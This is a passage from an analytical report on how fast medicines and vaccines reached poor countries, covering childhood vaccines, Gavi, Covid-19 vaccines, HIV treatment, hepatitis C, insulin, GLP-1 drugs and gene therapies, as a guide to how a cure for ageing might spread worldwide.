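Here $m_{d,i}$ is country $i$'s death rate from disease $d$ in 1940. $I_{dt}$ is 0 until the decade of the worldwide breakthrough against that disease and 1 afterwards. A country that lost 177 people per 100,000 to tuberculosis in 1940 would have a predicted rate of 177 that year and zero from 1950. The countries with the most tuberculosis, pneumonia and malaria should therefore have gained the most.

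Deaths from tuberculosis fell from an average of 177 per 100,000 people in 1940 to 27 in 1960, and deaths from pneumonia from 208 to 62. Across the diseases, death rates did not fall before the breakthrough, but they fell by about 24 per 100,000 in the decade it happened and by a further 19 in the next. The second fall suggests that the treatments took more than ten years to spread fully within countries. Life expectancy rose fastest where it had been lowest.

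| Countries, by income in 1940 | Life expectancy in 1940 | Life expectancy in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 65.1 | 74.3 |
| Middle-income | 50.9 | 69.7 |
| Poor | 40.6 | 61.9 |

The gap in life expectancy between rich and poor countries halved, from about 24 years to 12. New drugs contributed, as did better public health and food. None of the 47 countries studied is in Africa, because reliable data from 1940 were lacking, so the study cannot show how fast the drugs reached the continent where access is now worst.

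The closest parallel from this period to a one-off cure for ageing is the campaign against yaws, a disfiguring skin and bone infection that a single injection of long-acting penicillin cures. Between 1952 and 1964, WHO and UNICEF sent teams through villages in 46 countries and treated about 50 million people, which cut cases by about 95 per cent. Governments then wound down the teams, and by the late 1970s yaws was returning. Malaria also came back in many places in the 1970s and 1980s, as funding fell and mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides. Reinfection would not be a problem with a one-off cure for ageing, but teams would still have to return for each new generation.

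Acemoglu and Johnson found no evidence that longer lives made countries richer per person. A 1 per cent rise in life expectancy increased population by 1.7 to 2 per cent, and total output did not grow enough to match. In *Disease and Development Revisited* (2013), Bloom, Canning and Fink object that the result holds only if a country's initial health has no effect on its later growth, which they think unlikely because healthier children become more productive adults. Acemoglu and Johnson replied that they still found no gain after allowing for this. The dispute is relevant to de Grey's claim that treating ageing would quickly pay for itself, but it does not settle it, because he expects most of the savings to come from the cost of caring for old people, which mid-century drugs did not remove.

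### Childhood vaccines and Gavi

The combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, known as DTP, dates from the late 1940s. In 1974, when WHO began a programme to vaccinate every child, fewer than 5 per cent of infants in developing countries were getting it. In the 1980s, UNICEF and WHO persuaded governments to run national vaccination drives, and the share of the world's infants who got all three doses rose from about 20 per cent in 1980 to about 75 per cent in 1990. This rise of more than five percentage points a year was slightly faster than in the best electricity campaigns. As with electricity, most of the delay came before anyone organised a campaign.

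The vaccine against hepatitis B, a virus that can cause liver cancer decades after infection, shows how much access can still lag after the price has fallen. Regulators first licensed it in 1981, and for some years it cost around $100, according to *Global challenges of implementing human papillomavirus vaccines*. Alfred Prince, a researcher in New York, wanted a version that poor countries could afford. In 1984 the New York Blood Center licensed his method to a South Korean company, and an international task force then bought the vaccine at $1 a dose (*Global regulatory reforms to promote equitable vaccine access in the next pandemic*).

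The hepatitis B vaccine spread slowly even at $1 a dose. WHO recommended in 1992 that every country give it to children, but many could not afford to start (Weinbaum, Goldstein and Subiadur, 2004, *Hepatitis B in Women*). China made the same recommendation that year, yet clinics charged fees that kept out all but the richest families (*Hepatitis B and liver cancer knowledge and practices*). China's government made the vaccine free in poorer provinces from 2002 and everywhere by 2005. Among children born in 2003, 90 per cent completed the course, up from 71 per cent of those born in 1997.

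Much of the change elsewhere was due to Gavi, an alliance of governments, UN agencies, companies and donors set up in 2000 to buy vaccines for the poorest countries. When Gavi began, most low- and middle-income countries were vaccinating almost no children against hepatitis B or yellow fever, although regulators had first licensed the yellow fever vaccine in 1935 (*Charting the evolution of approaches employed by the Global Alliance for Vaccines*). Hepatitis B vaccine coverage in WHO's African region rose from 5 per cent in 2000 to 76 per cent in 2015 (*Cancer prevention in Africa*). Worldwide, it rose from 1 per cent of infants in 1990 to 85 per cent in 2019 (*Hepatitis B Vaccines*).

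*Vaccine delivery* (Gosnell, Braid and Basnak, 2023), a study for Rethink Priorities, traces a similar delay for the vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis and pneumonia in small children. The United States licensed the vaccine in 1987. In 1997 the Gambia became the first poor country to give it to all infants, and could do so only because the manufacturer donated it. Half of the richer countries had adopted it by 1998 and half of the poorer ones by 2008. Price was the main obstacle, but governments of poor countries also did not know how many children Hib was killing, and a trial in the Gambia did not begin until six years after the vaccine went on sale in America. A cure for ageing would not face the same uncertainty about how many people need it, because everyone ages.

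Treatments can reach poor countries late for reasons other than neglect. Poor countries went almost sixty years without Jonas Salk's injected polio vaccine, licensed in 1955, because they preferred the oral one, which was cheaper and better at stopping transmission. WHO later wanted every country to add the injection as a step towards eradication. In 2014 Nepal became the first country to do so with Gavi's support, and by 2019 every country had introduced it, even though manufacturers had delivered only about half the doses they had promised UNICEF.

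*Assessing vaccine introduction and uptake timelines in Gavi-supported countries* (Luthra, Jin and colleagues, 2021) followed vaccines against six diseases in 69 countries. The median time from a vaccine's first licence anywhere to its first use in any of the 69 was 5.4 years. Each country then had to apply for money, wait for approval and prepare, and a third of introductions came at least a year later than planned. But once a country had started, it typically took only 1.4 years to give the new vaccine to nearly as many children as already got DTP.

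That last target is modest, since a country whose clinics reach half of its children meets it by giving the new vaccine to about half. Even so, the five-in-one vaccine that includes Hib took 20.5 years from its first licence to meet the target across all 69 countries. The newer versions of the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia, got halfway to the target in 8.1 years.

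The fastest was a vaccine against meningitis A, which health workers in Africa began giving 0.6 years after its first licence. It had been designed for Africa from the start, at a price below 50 cents a dose, and WHO's advisers and Gavi had endorsed it before any regulator did. About 100 million people aged 1 to 29 received it in two years.

The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, was the slowest to spread. Girls need it at around age ten, when most health systems have no regular contact with them, so countries had to find a new way to deliver it. It was also expensive and in short supply. By 2021, 71 per cent of low-income countries had not adopted it, compared with 12 per cent of high-income ones, according to *Status of New Vaccine Introduction*. About a third of the world's girls had received a dose by 2025, nineteen years after the first licence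 (Health Policy Watch's *Global Reduction in Unvaccinated Children*).

Gavi has also left a gap among middle-income countries. In 2021, 39 per cent of them had not adopted the vaccine against rotavirus, a major cause of childhood diarrhoea, compared with 25 per cent of low-income countries. Countries that are too rich for Gavi's help and don't buy vaccines jointly often pay more per dose, according to NCIRS, Australia's immunisation research centre. If a cure for ageing followed the same pattern, people in Thailand or Peru could wait longer for it than people in Rwanda.

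### Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first vaccination outside a trial took place on 8 December that year. By the end of 2021 about 4.5 billion people, more than half the world, had received at least one dose. Most of them were adults. A cure for ageing that reached half of its patients in five years would add about a quarter as many people in its peak year.

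At the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Rich governments had ordered most of the early supply before regulators approved any vaccine. COVAX, the scheme to buy vaccines for poorer countries, relied heavily on a manufacturer in India, and India stopped most exports in the spring of 2021 to deal with its own epidemic.

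Watson and colleagues, in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented and how many resulted from the shortfall in vaccination. They fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. Based on officially reported Covid deaths, they estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths. Based on excess deaths, the number above what is normal for the time of year, the estimate was 19.8 million, or 63 per cent of all the deaths that would have occurred without vaccines.

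COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20 per cent of each country's people by the end of 2021. Meeting that target everywhere could have averted another 45 per cent of the deaths in low-income countries, according to Healio's *COVID-19 vaccines saved nearly 20M lives in first year, study finds* (2022). Meeting WHO's target of 40 per cent would have saved about 600,000 more lives worldwide (CIDRAP's *COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 1 year*). That would have added only 3 per cent to the estimated 19.8 million lives that vaccines did save, partly because low-income countries have young populations and Covid mostly kills the old. The estimate is uncertain because many poor countries do not register most deaths, so the missing figures had to be modelled.

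By 2022 there were plenty of Covid vaccine doses, but coverage in low-income countries rose only to about a third. Many people there had already had Covid, most were young, and clinics had more urgent work. Unequal supply explains why poor countries waited in 2021, but not why most of their people never got a dose.

### Oral rehydration salts

Diarrhoea kills children mainly by dehydrating them. In the late 1960s doctors in Dhaka and Calcutta showed that patients could replace the lost water, while still ill, by drinking water with the right amounts of sugar and salt. A packet of the mix costs well under a dollar, and a parent can prepare it at home. It has been available in most poor countries since about 1980.

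UNICEF estimates that a little under half of the world's children with diarrhoea get oral rehydration salts. The figure includes mild cases, because the surveys ask parents whether a child received the salts but do not record how ill the child was (Our World in Data, 2026). But several hundred thousand children under five still die of diarrhoea every year, so many severe cases must be going untreated. The share treated varies widely among poor countries, from below 20 per cent in Chad and Cameroon to around 85 per cent in Sierra Leone, where the government has made several changes to improve access, according to Our World in Data. In the 1980s the Bangladeshi charity BRAC sent women to more than 12 million homes to teach mothers to mix the solution themselves, and Bangladesh now has one of the highest rates of use in the world.

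Oral rehydration salts do not stop diarrhoea, so they can seem not to be working even while they are saving a child's life. In a 2024 experiment with more than 2,000 private providers in India, Zachary Wagner and colleagues tested why health workers fail to recommend the salts. They sent actors posing as fathers of sick children, and gave some providers free supplies. The biggest cause, explaining about 42 per cent of the failures, was that providers wrongly thought patients did not want the salts. Running out of stock explained only 6 per cent. Providers might make the same mistake about a drug that only slowed ageing, whose benefit would be as hard to see as that of chlorine in drinking water.

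### Hepatitis C

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly destroys the liver. Since the mid-2010s, a 12-week course of tablets has cured about 95 per cent of patients, whereas people with HIV must take their drugs for life. The first of the new hepatitis C drugs went on sale in the United States in December 2013 at $84,000 a course.

Only 20 per cent of people eligible for hepatitis C treatment have received it since 2015, according to WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026*, and WHO estimates that the virus still killed 240,000 people in 2024. A summary by EMJ's *Viral Hepatitis* reports that 24 million people have been diagnosed and 13 million treated. Those figures imply that about 65 million people needed treatment, so more than half have never been diagnosed. The virus causes few symptoms for decades, and many infected people are drug users or prisoners, who have poor access to health services.

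Egypt had one of the highest rates of hepatitis C infection in the world, around one adult in ten. The cause was a government campaign from the 1950s to the 1980s that gave millions of people injections against a parasitic worm, often with improperly sterilised needles. In 2014 Egypt negotiated a price of $900 for a course of hepatitis C treatment, about one per cent of the American price, and local companies then made copies for less than $100.

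Between October 2018 and April 2019 the Egyptian government tested almost 50 million adults for hepatitis C, four-fifths of its target, and more than a million infected people started treatment. Imam Waked and colleagues (2020) put the campaign's cost at about $207 million, or roughly $4 for each person tested. Egypt, with 1.4 per cent of the world's population, has now treated over four million people, about a third of everyone treated worldwide. Outside Egypt, only about 15 per cent of the people who need the cure have received it.

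### What separated the fast cases from the slow ones

The table shows how long several of these treatments took to reach half of the people who needed them. The dates are approximate, and those for childhood vaccines come from WHO and UNICEF coverage estimates.

| Treatment | First sale or distribution | Years until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| DTP vaccine | Late 1940s | Nearly 40 |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | 1981 | About 24 |
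| Hib vaccine | 1987 | About 26 |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | 2000 | About 21 |
| Covid-19 vaccine | 2020 | About 1 |
| HPV vaccine | 2006 | Not yet (a third by 2025) |
| Hepatitis C tablets | 2013 | Not yet (a fifth by 2024) |
| Oral rehydration salts | 1970s | Not yet (a little under half) |

Newer childhood vaccines have spread faster than older ones, but they still took over 20 years. Reaching people was usually quick once someone had the money and responsibility for doing it. It took two years to clear smallpox from most of western and central Africa, and seven months to test most adults in Egypt for hepatitis C. The long waits came earlier, while prices fell, donors decided what to fund and countries applied for support. The meningitis A vaccine shows that much of this waiting can be avoided if funders commit before a treatment is approved.

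The treatments that spread quickly also had an existing way of reaching people, or a government willing to create one. A new infant vaccine can be given at routine appointments, which 90 per cent of the world's babies already attend at least once, whereas HPV vaccine needed a new system. A cure for ageing would also need a new system, for about five billion adults, nearly 40 times as many people as are born in a year. Only the Covid-19 campaign has reached adults on that scale, and governments paid for it because the pandemic was an emergency that was also closing their economies. Ageing has always killed people, so it might not create the same urgency, although voters would have a much stronger personal interest in the treatment.

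A low price was not enough to ensure access, even for rehydration salts, which are almost free. Hepatitis B vaccine still needed a buyer at $1 a dose. But a high price can prevent access altogether, and Egypt's hepatitis C campaign would have been impossible at $84,000 a course. Unlike hepatitis C tablets, a cure for ageing would not require a test to find out who needed it, unless regulators approved it only for people with a particular disease.

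If a cure were a cheap one-off treatment that donors had agreed to buy in advance, it could plausibly reach half of the world's adults in five to ten years. If the money had to be found afterwards, that would probably take 20 years or more, judging by childhood vaccines. Reaching the last tenth would take longer still. In 2025, 85 per cent of infants got all three doses of the DTP vaccine, a share that has hardly changed since 2009, and an estimated 13.5 million got none, according to UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026).

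## Lifelong medicines and complex procedures

A daily tablet against ageing would need an uninterrupted supply, and a treatment like today's gene therapies might keep each patient in a specialist hospital for weeks. Both would be harder to deliver than a vaccine. The best evidence on lifelong treatment comes from HIV, for which poor countries and their donors have built the largest programme of its kind.

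### HIV treatment since 1996

HIV drugs stop the virus from multiplying but do not clear it from the body, so people have to take them for life. At a conference in Vancouver in 1996, researchers showed that combinations of the drugs could turn a fatal infection into a manageable one. Rich countries adopted them within months, and AIDS deaths in the United States fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997. In Africa in 2000, one in a thousand people with HIV had treatment ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011, *Driving a decade of change*). The drugs then cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year.

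Many experts thought poor countries should not try to provide antiretroviral drugs for HIV. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* (Ford, Calmy and Mills, 2011) reports that UN agencies, academics and donors argued that the money would do more good if spent on prevention. They also feared that the treatment was too complicated for weak health systems, and that badly run programmes would breed drug-resistant virus.

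The price of HIV drugs fell first. In early 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year, compared with about $1,000 for the lowest price the original makers had announced for the same drugs. India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so Cipla could make this offer, and Indian companies could combine three drugs in one tablet even though three different companies held the patents in rich countries. In April 2001, after protests around the world, drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law meant to make medicines cheaper. That November the members of the World Trade Organization agreed that governments could put public health before patents.

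Cheap HIV drugs did not reach many people until there was money to buy and deliver them. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest*, a paper from the mid-2000s, estimates that, even after steep price cuts, about 300,000 people were on treatment out of six million who could benefit immediately. The Global Fund, which pools donors' money, began making grants in 2002, and the United States launched PEPFAR in 2003.

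Clinics also had to change how they treated patients. Malawi had 100 times fewer doctors per person than the United States, so nurses took over most of the work, and randomised trials later confirmed that this was safe. WHO recommended one simple drug combination as the standard and advised clinics not to wait for laboratory equipment before starting treatment.

The table shows what followed. The figures come from *Global HIV statistics* (2026) by UNAIDS, the UN's programme on HIV and AIDS, except for the coverage rates, which come from a longer report, UNAIDS (2026).

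| Year | People on treatment | Share of all people with HIV (%) | AIDS deaths in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | – | – | 2.1 million (the peak) |
| 2010 | 7.6 million | 24 | 1.3 million |
| 2015 | 16.8 million | 47 | 940,000 |
| 2020 | 26.3 million | 68 | 720,000 |
| 2024 | 31.1 million | 77 | 600,000 |
| 2025 | 32.1 million | 78 | 570,000 |

HIV treatment coverage passed 50% in about 2016, 20 years after the Vancouver conference and 15 after Cipla's offer, so this lifelong medicine did not reach most patients in poor countries within ten years of its first sale. But between 2010 and 2015 coverage rose by 4.6 percentage points a year, as fast as in the best electricity campaigns. The figures make the early years look slightly worse than they were, because until 2015 WHO advised treatment only for people whose immune systems had weakened past a certain point.

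Politics lengthened the delay in some places. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government held back treatment. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues estimated in 2008 that withholding treatment led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

Eastern and southern Africa has since overtaken richer regions. In 2025, 85 per cent of people with HIV there were receiving HIV treatment, compared with 80 per cent in western and central Europe and North America. The figure was only 56 per cent in eastern Europe and central Asia, where many patients inject drugs and avoid official clinics. Of the 8.9 million people worldwide without treatment, about five million do not know they have the virus.

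HIV also shows that medicine can be a small part of the cost of treatment. Friends of the Global Fight (2026), an American advocacy group, puts the drugs at $35 a year per patient, down from $75 in 2018. At that price, tablets for the 29 million patients in developing countries would cost about $1 billion a year. Total spending on HIV in low- and middle-income countries was $17.6 billion in 2025. Some of the difference pays for prevention, and some countries pay more for their drugs, but much of it goes on staff, testing and clinics. A tablet for ageing that cost a few dollars a year could still be expensive to provide if patients needed regular check-ups.

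### What the funding cuts did

International funding for HIV fell by 18 per cent in 2025, largely because the United States cut its aid. Treatment, which is lifelong, mostly survived this sudden loss. UNAIDS reports that the number of people taking the drugs still rose by 3 per cent, compared with an average of 4 per cent in earlier years, as governments in affected countries spent more of their own money and gave treatment priority.

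Prevention suffered much more. The number of people taking preventive tablets fell by more than half in Cameroon, Nigeria and Zambia, but by only 8 per cent in South Africa. Countries that depended most on donors remain exposed. In 2024 outside funding covered 90 per cent of treatment in a group of western and central African countries, compared with 38 per cent in eastern and southern Africa.

PEPFAR's own results are harder to interpret. Think Global Health's *As Defunded HIV Programs Thin, Uneven Resilience Emerges* reports 20.3 million people on treatment in the third quarter of 2025, almost the same as a year before. *US figures suggest HIV aid was maintained* (2026), in the South African newspaper The Herald, also cites PEPFAR but reports a fall from 19.4 million to 17.4 million. *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data*, by the American health research organisation KFF, also reports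 a stable total, but with fewer people starting treatment.

Analysts at the Center for Global Development argue that even a stable number of people on treatment is a loss, because that number had been growing by at least 5 per cent in every age group from 12 upwards. They also note that PEPFAR tested 17.2 million people in the last quarter of its 2025 financial year, down from 21.9 million. HIV i-Base's *CHAI reports impact of cuts in HIV, CD4 and viral load testing* shows that, in eight countries that supplied data, 9 per cent fewer people started treatment in 2025 than in 2024.

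In nine countries the number of children on HIV treatment fell by 11 per cent. The US State Department says similar falls in its own programme happened because fewer children have HIV, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), but the research group amfAR found that clinics had closed and services had shrunk.

AIDS deaths fell again in 2025, but this is weak evidence that the cuts did little harm, because untreated HIV typically takes about ten years to kill. Most of the deaths among people who missed a test in 2025 would come in the 2030s.

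A gap in treatment might do less harm with an ageing drug than with HIV drugs. When people stop taking HIV drugs, the virus usually returns within weeks. Someone who missed a year of a drug that stopped ageing might only age by a year, and could reverse that if the drug also rejuvenated them.

### Lenacapavir, an injection every six months

Lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead, prevents HIV infection for six months at a time. It is a useful comparison for an ageing treatment because healthy people have to keep taking it to stay protected. In a trial in South Africa and Uganda, reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received it caught HIV.

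Gilead, donors and governments prepared for wide access to lenacapavir before it went on sale for HIV prevention. In October 2024 Gilead licensed six companies to make cheap copies for 120 low- and middle-income countries, according to Unitaid, an agency that helps to bring new medicines to poorer countries. The FDA approved the injection for prevention in June 2025. Eswatini received its first supply five months later, as Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir* reports. By contrast, Africa had waited years for the first HIV drug combinations.

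Getting the drug to people has taken longer than getting it to countries. By April 2026 nine African countries had received about 135,000 doses, but the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI 2026) counted just over 11,000 people in eight countries who had started the drug. Use then grew quickly, reaching 175,000 people in nine countries by October, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026).

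By the middle of the year, the drug itself was in short supply. Reporters from *Science* who visited South Africa and Zambia in June found far too little of it (Pulitzer Center, 2026). aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* also reports that demand exceeded supply in some countries.

Generic copies should ease the shortage. The FDA approved one made by the Indian company Dr Reddy's in October 2026, and The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026) announced the first shipment, to Zambia, in November. From 2027 copies should cost $40 a year, the same as daily preventive tablets, according to Devex's *HIV prevention drug lenacapavir is about to get cheaper in 2027*. Gilead's American list price is about $28,000 a year, roughly 700 times as much. A profit-seeking company would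 also want to price a cure for ageing by ability to pay, and here such pricing has helped poor countries get the drug early. The licence excludes Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although Gilead tested the drug on volunteers in all four.

The United States and the Global Fund aim to reach three million people by the end of 2028 (The Global Fund, *U.S. and Global Fund Expand Commitment to Long-Acting HIV Prevention*, 2026). So far they have reached about 6 per cent of that number, and it is too early to know how many people will return every six months. Experience with the older preventive tablets is a reason for caution. Few people in Zambia and Eswatini use them, partly because taking a pill every day is a burden, according to the CDC's *Rollout of Long-Acting Injectable Lenacapavir for HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis*.

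A yearly dose of ivermectin tablets controls river blindness, and the company Merck has given the drug away since 1987. In remote African villages, volunteers hand out the tablets and measure each person against a marked pole to choose the dose. In 2023 the tablets reached about two-thirds of the roughly 250 million people who needed them. This suggests that yearly treatment can work almost without clinics if the drug is safe enough for volunteers to give.

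### Blood pressure drugs

High blood pressure is probably the closest parallel to ageing. It affects a large share of older adults, causes no symptoms for years and raises the risk of death from heart attacks and strokes. Doctors have had well-tolerated drugs for it since the late 1950s, and a year's supply of a common one, amlodipine, costs bulk buyers less than $10.

WHO's *Global report on hypertension* (2025) estimates that 1.4 billion people had high blood pressure in 2024 and that just over one in five of them had it under control. In 99 countries and territories, the share with it under control was below 20 per cent. All the medicines that WHO recommends were generally available in 93 per cent of high-income countries and 28 per cent of low-income ones.

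Patients miss out on effective treatment mostly because of problems before or after they buy a pill. NCD-RisC, a network of researchers, estimated that in 2019 about 47 per cent of women and 38 per cent of men with high blood pressure took medicine for it, but only 23 per cent of women and 18 per cent of men with the condition had it under control. Many people have never had a diagnosis, and about half of those taking pills take too few or the wrong ones. A treatment for ageing might have the same problems if doctors had to adjust the dose for each person.

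Better organisation can greatly raise the share of patients whose high blood pressure is under control. Kaiser Permanente, an American insurer that runs its own hospitals, raised that share among its members in northern California from 44 per cent in 2001 to 80 per cent in 2009. It kept a list of every patient with high blood pressure, set a simple standard treatment and let medical assistants do the follow-up checks. South Korea has reached 59 per cent nationally, and WHO reports that parts of Bangladesh went from 15 to 56 per cent between 2019 and 2025.

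Poor countries do almost as badly at treating patients who know they are in danger. In 2011 Salim Yusuf and colleagues published a survey of 17 countries that covered people who had already had a heart attack or stroke. In the rich countries 66.5 per cent of them took a statin, a cheap daily pill that lowers cholesterol, compared with 3.3 per cent in the poorest countries.

HIV drugs cost several times as much as blood pressure pills, yet they reach a far larger share of patients. Donors funded HIV programmes that had their own clinics, supply chains and targets, while most countries left blood pressure treatment to ordinary health services. If governments treated a daily pill for ageing as a routine prescription, its coverage in poor countries would probably be closer to that of blood pressure pills than to that of HIV drugs.

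### Insulin

Doctors in Toronto gave the first successful insulin injection in January 1922, and the discoverers sold their patent to the University of Toronto for a token sum so that no one could monopolise the drug. A century later, WHO estimated that more than 60 million people with type 2 diabetes, the more common kind, needed insulin and that only about half of them could get it. Sanjay Basu and colleagues calculated in 2018 that insulin use in Africa would have to rise about sevenfold to meet the need.

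People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin and die if they can't get it. Gabriel Gregory and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a ten-year-old who developed the disease in a low-income country would live another 13 years on average, compared with 65 in a high-income country.

Price explains part of the gap. Three companies sell more than 90 per cent of the world's insulin. Dzintars Gotham and colleagues calculated in 2018 that makers could profitably sell a year's supply of ordinary human insulin for $72 or less, but many patients pay more. Insulin is harder to copy than a simple pill because living cells make it and regulators demand more evidence that a copy works.

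The rest of the gap arises because patients must keep insulin cool, inject it every day and measure their blood sugar to get the dose right. In many poor countries, test strips cost a family more than the drug. If a cure for ageing were an injected protein, patients would face several of the same problems, although they might not need a precise daily dose.

### Weight-loss drugs and mass demand

GLP-1 drugs, which reduce appetite, are the best recent test of what happens when very large numbers of people want the same new drug. The Danish company Novo Nordisk began selling one of them, semaglutide, as Ozempic for diabetes in 2018 and as Wegovy for obesity in 2021. Both are weekly injections.

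Demand for semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug, grew faster than manufacturers could increase production. The drug was on the FDA's shortage list from 2022 until February 2025, and during that time American pharmacies could legally mix their own versions. In a November 2025 KFF poll, 12 per cent of American adults said they were taking a GLP-1 drug. That is roughly 30 million people, nearly as many as take HIV drugs worldwide.

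Prices have fallen while the American patents are still in force. Wegovy's list price was about $1,350 a month at its launch, and by late 2025 Novo Nordisk was selling it directly for about $350 a month to patients paying cash. In January 2026 a tablet version went on sale from about $150 a month for the lowest dose. The main cause of these lower prices was competition from Eli Lilly's rival drug. The fall from $1,350 to $350 took a little over four years and averaged about 26 per cent a year, roughly half the rate that Kurzweil gave for information technology. This overstates the real fall, since insurers had always paid less than the list price, but it shows that a patented drug can get cheaper quickly when two companies compete for a huge market. An ageing drug with a single maker would not face that competition.

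WHO added GLP-1 drugs to its list of essential medicines in September 2025, for people with diabetes and certain other conditions. That December it published its first guideline on using them for obesity, which affects more than a billion people. It recommended long-term treatment for adults, but only conditionally, because of the cost, the lack of long-term evidence and the state of many health systems. WHO expected production to be enough for about 100 million people by 2030, fewer than one in ten of those who could benefit.

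Copies of semaglutide may improve on that forecast. The main patent expired in India and China in March 2026, a little over eight years after the drug's first sale, which is earlier than usual for a new medicine. Indian companies put copies on sale within days. The cheapest was about $15 a month for a starting dose, around an eighth of what Novo Nordisk had charged for Wegovy in India a few months earlier.

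Copies faced more obstacles elsewhere. In China, Novo Nordisk had already cut the price of its higher Wegovy doses by about half. More than ten Chinese companies were developing copies, which needed their own clinical trials. In Canada, protection ended in January 2026, but no company yet had approval to sell a copy, so patients waited months.

Even in India, semaglutide costs about $180 a year, five times the price of HIV drugs, and most Indian patients pay for such medicines themselves. The price could fall much further. Melissa Barber and colleagues estimated in 2024 that companies could profitably make the drug for between $0.89 and $4.73 a month.

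Many people who start GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide do not continue. Patricia Rodriguez and colleagues followed about 125,000 American patients and reported in 2025 that 65 per cent of those without diabetes and 47 per cent of those with it had stopped within a year. In an earlier trial of semaglutide, patients regained two-thirds of their lost weight within a year of stopping. Many people stop because of cost or side effects, so a cheap ageing pill with few side effects would keep more of its users. But high demand when a lifelong drug launches is a poor guide to how many people will be taking it five years later.

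### Gene and cell therapies

Sickle cell disease is an inherited disorder that deforms red blood cells, so they block small vessels and cause severe pain, organ damage and early death. Casgevy, made by the American company Vertex, edits a patient's blood-forming cells to produce a healthy form of haemoglobin that the body normally stops making after birth. In its main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

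The treatment takes most of a year. Doctors first collect the patient's blood-forming cells, often over several hospital visits, and send them to a factory, which can take up to six months to edit and test them. The patient then has chemotherapy, which can cause infertility, to destroy the remaining bone marrow. After receiving the edited cells, the patient spends four to six weeks in hospital until the new marrow works.

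Regulators in Britain and the United States approved Casgevy in late 2023. By the end of 2025 fewer than 100 people had received it, including some with a related disease, beta thalassaemia. Vertex puts the number of eligible patients in North America, Europe and the Middle East at about 60,000, so fewer than one in 600 had been treated. The $2.2 million price is part of the reason, but insurers in rich countries have mostly agreed to pay. Much of the delay comes from the long preparation and the small number of hospitals able to give the treatment, and some patients hesitate over the chemotherapy.

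Most people with sickle cell disease live elsewhere. The Global Burden of Disease project estimated that 7.7 million people had it in 2021 and that more than three-quarters of the babies born with it were in sub-Saharan Africa. Vertex does not sell Casgevy in any country there. Even if the company gave it away, hardly any hospital in the region could use it, because very few do bone marrow transplants. Most African countries do not test newborns for the disease, and many children die undiagnosed.

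Most of these children do not get hydroxyurea either, although it is a much simpler treatment, an old, off-patent drug that patients take by mouth every day. Léon Tshilolo and colleagues gave it to about 600 children in Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Kenya and Uganda, and reported in 2019 that pain crises fell by about half and deaths by more than that. Some African countries have since begun to provide it, but even a better drug would help few children in places where clinics do not find patients and follow them up.

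Some other gene therapies are cheaper or easier to give. In October 2023 Indian regulators approved NexCAR19, a cancer treatment that re-engineers a patient's own immune cells. It costs about $50,000, while comparable American products cost more than $370,000. Zolgensma, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in babies, costs $2.1 million in the United States but needs only a single infusion into a vein, with no chemotherapy. It went on sale in 2019, and more than 4,000 children had received it by 2024.

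For ageing, the difference in how Casgevy and Zolgensma are given matters more than the price of either. If every patient needed a month in hospital, treating five billion adults over ten years would occupy about 42 million beds at all times. The world has somewhat more than 20 million hospital beds. It could not build and staff enough extra beds in a few years, whatever it spent, so a cure given like Casgevy would stay rare for decades even in rich countries. An injection that edited cells inside the body would avoid most of this hospital care, and researchers are working on such treatments for sickle cell disease. ER-100 already takes this simpler form, as an injection into the eye.

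Ordinary surgery spreads further than gene therapy but still slowly. Cataract surgery usually takes less than half an hour and restores sight permanently. In 2022, Ian McCormick and colleagues compared surveys from 55 countries. They found that the share of people over 50 who needed the operation and had received it with a good result ranged from under 4 per cent in Guinea-Bissau to 70 per cent in Hungary. Procedures that patients must repeat spread less well. Thaminda Liyanage and colleagues estimated that at least 4.9 million people with kidney failure needed dialysis or a transplant in 2010 but only 2.6 million had either, even though transplants had reached the average country with data some 40 years earlier.

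### Treatment types ranked by speed and coverage

The table below ranks the kinds of treatment from the fastest and widest coverage to the slowest and narrowest. The top and bottom ranks are fairly certain. The order of the yearly treatment and the daily pill is much less certain, because the yearly treatment's rank is based mainly on ivermectin, a free drug, and lenacapavir is too new to count.

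Access can differ more within a row than between rows. HIV treatment requires a daily pill for life, and 85 per cent of patients in eastern and southern Africa receive it. Hepatitis C treatment takes only one 12-week course, yet about a fifth of patients worldwide have had it. A daily pill with a dedicated programme can therefore reach a larger share of patients than a short course without one. No programme has yet overcome the limits of a procedure that needs a specialist hospital.

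| Kind of treatment | Years until half of those in need had it | Highest coverage so far | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pill, injection or short course | About 1 (Covid-19 vaccine) to nearly 40 (DTP vaccine) | About 85 per cent of the world's infants (DTP) | About a fifth after 11 years (hepatitis C tablets) |
| Yearly pill or injection | Roughly 20 (ivermectin) | About two-thirds (ivermectin) | 175,000 people after one year (lenacapavir) |
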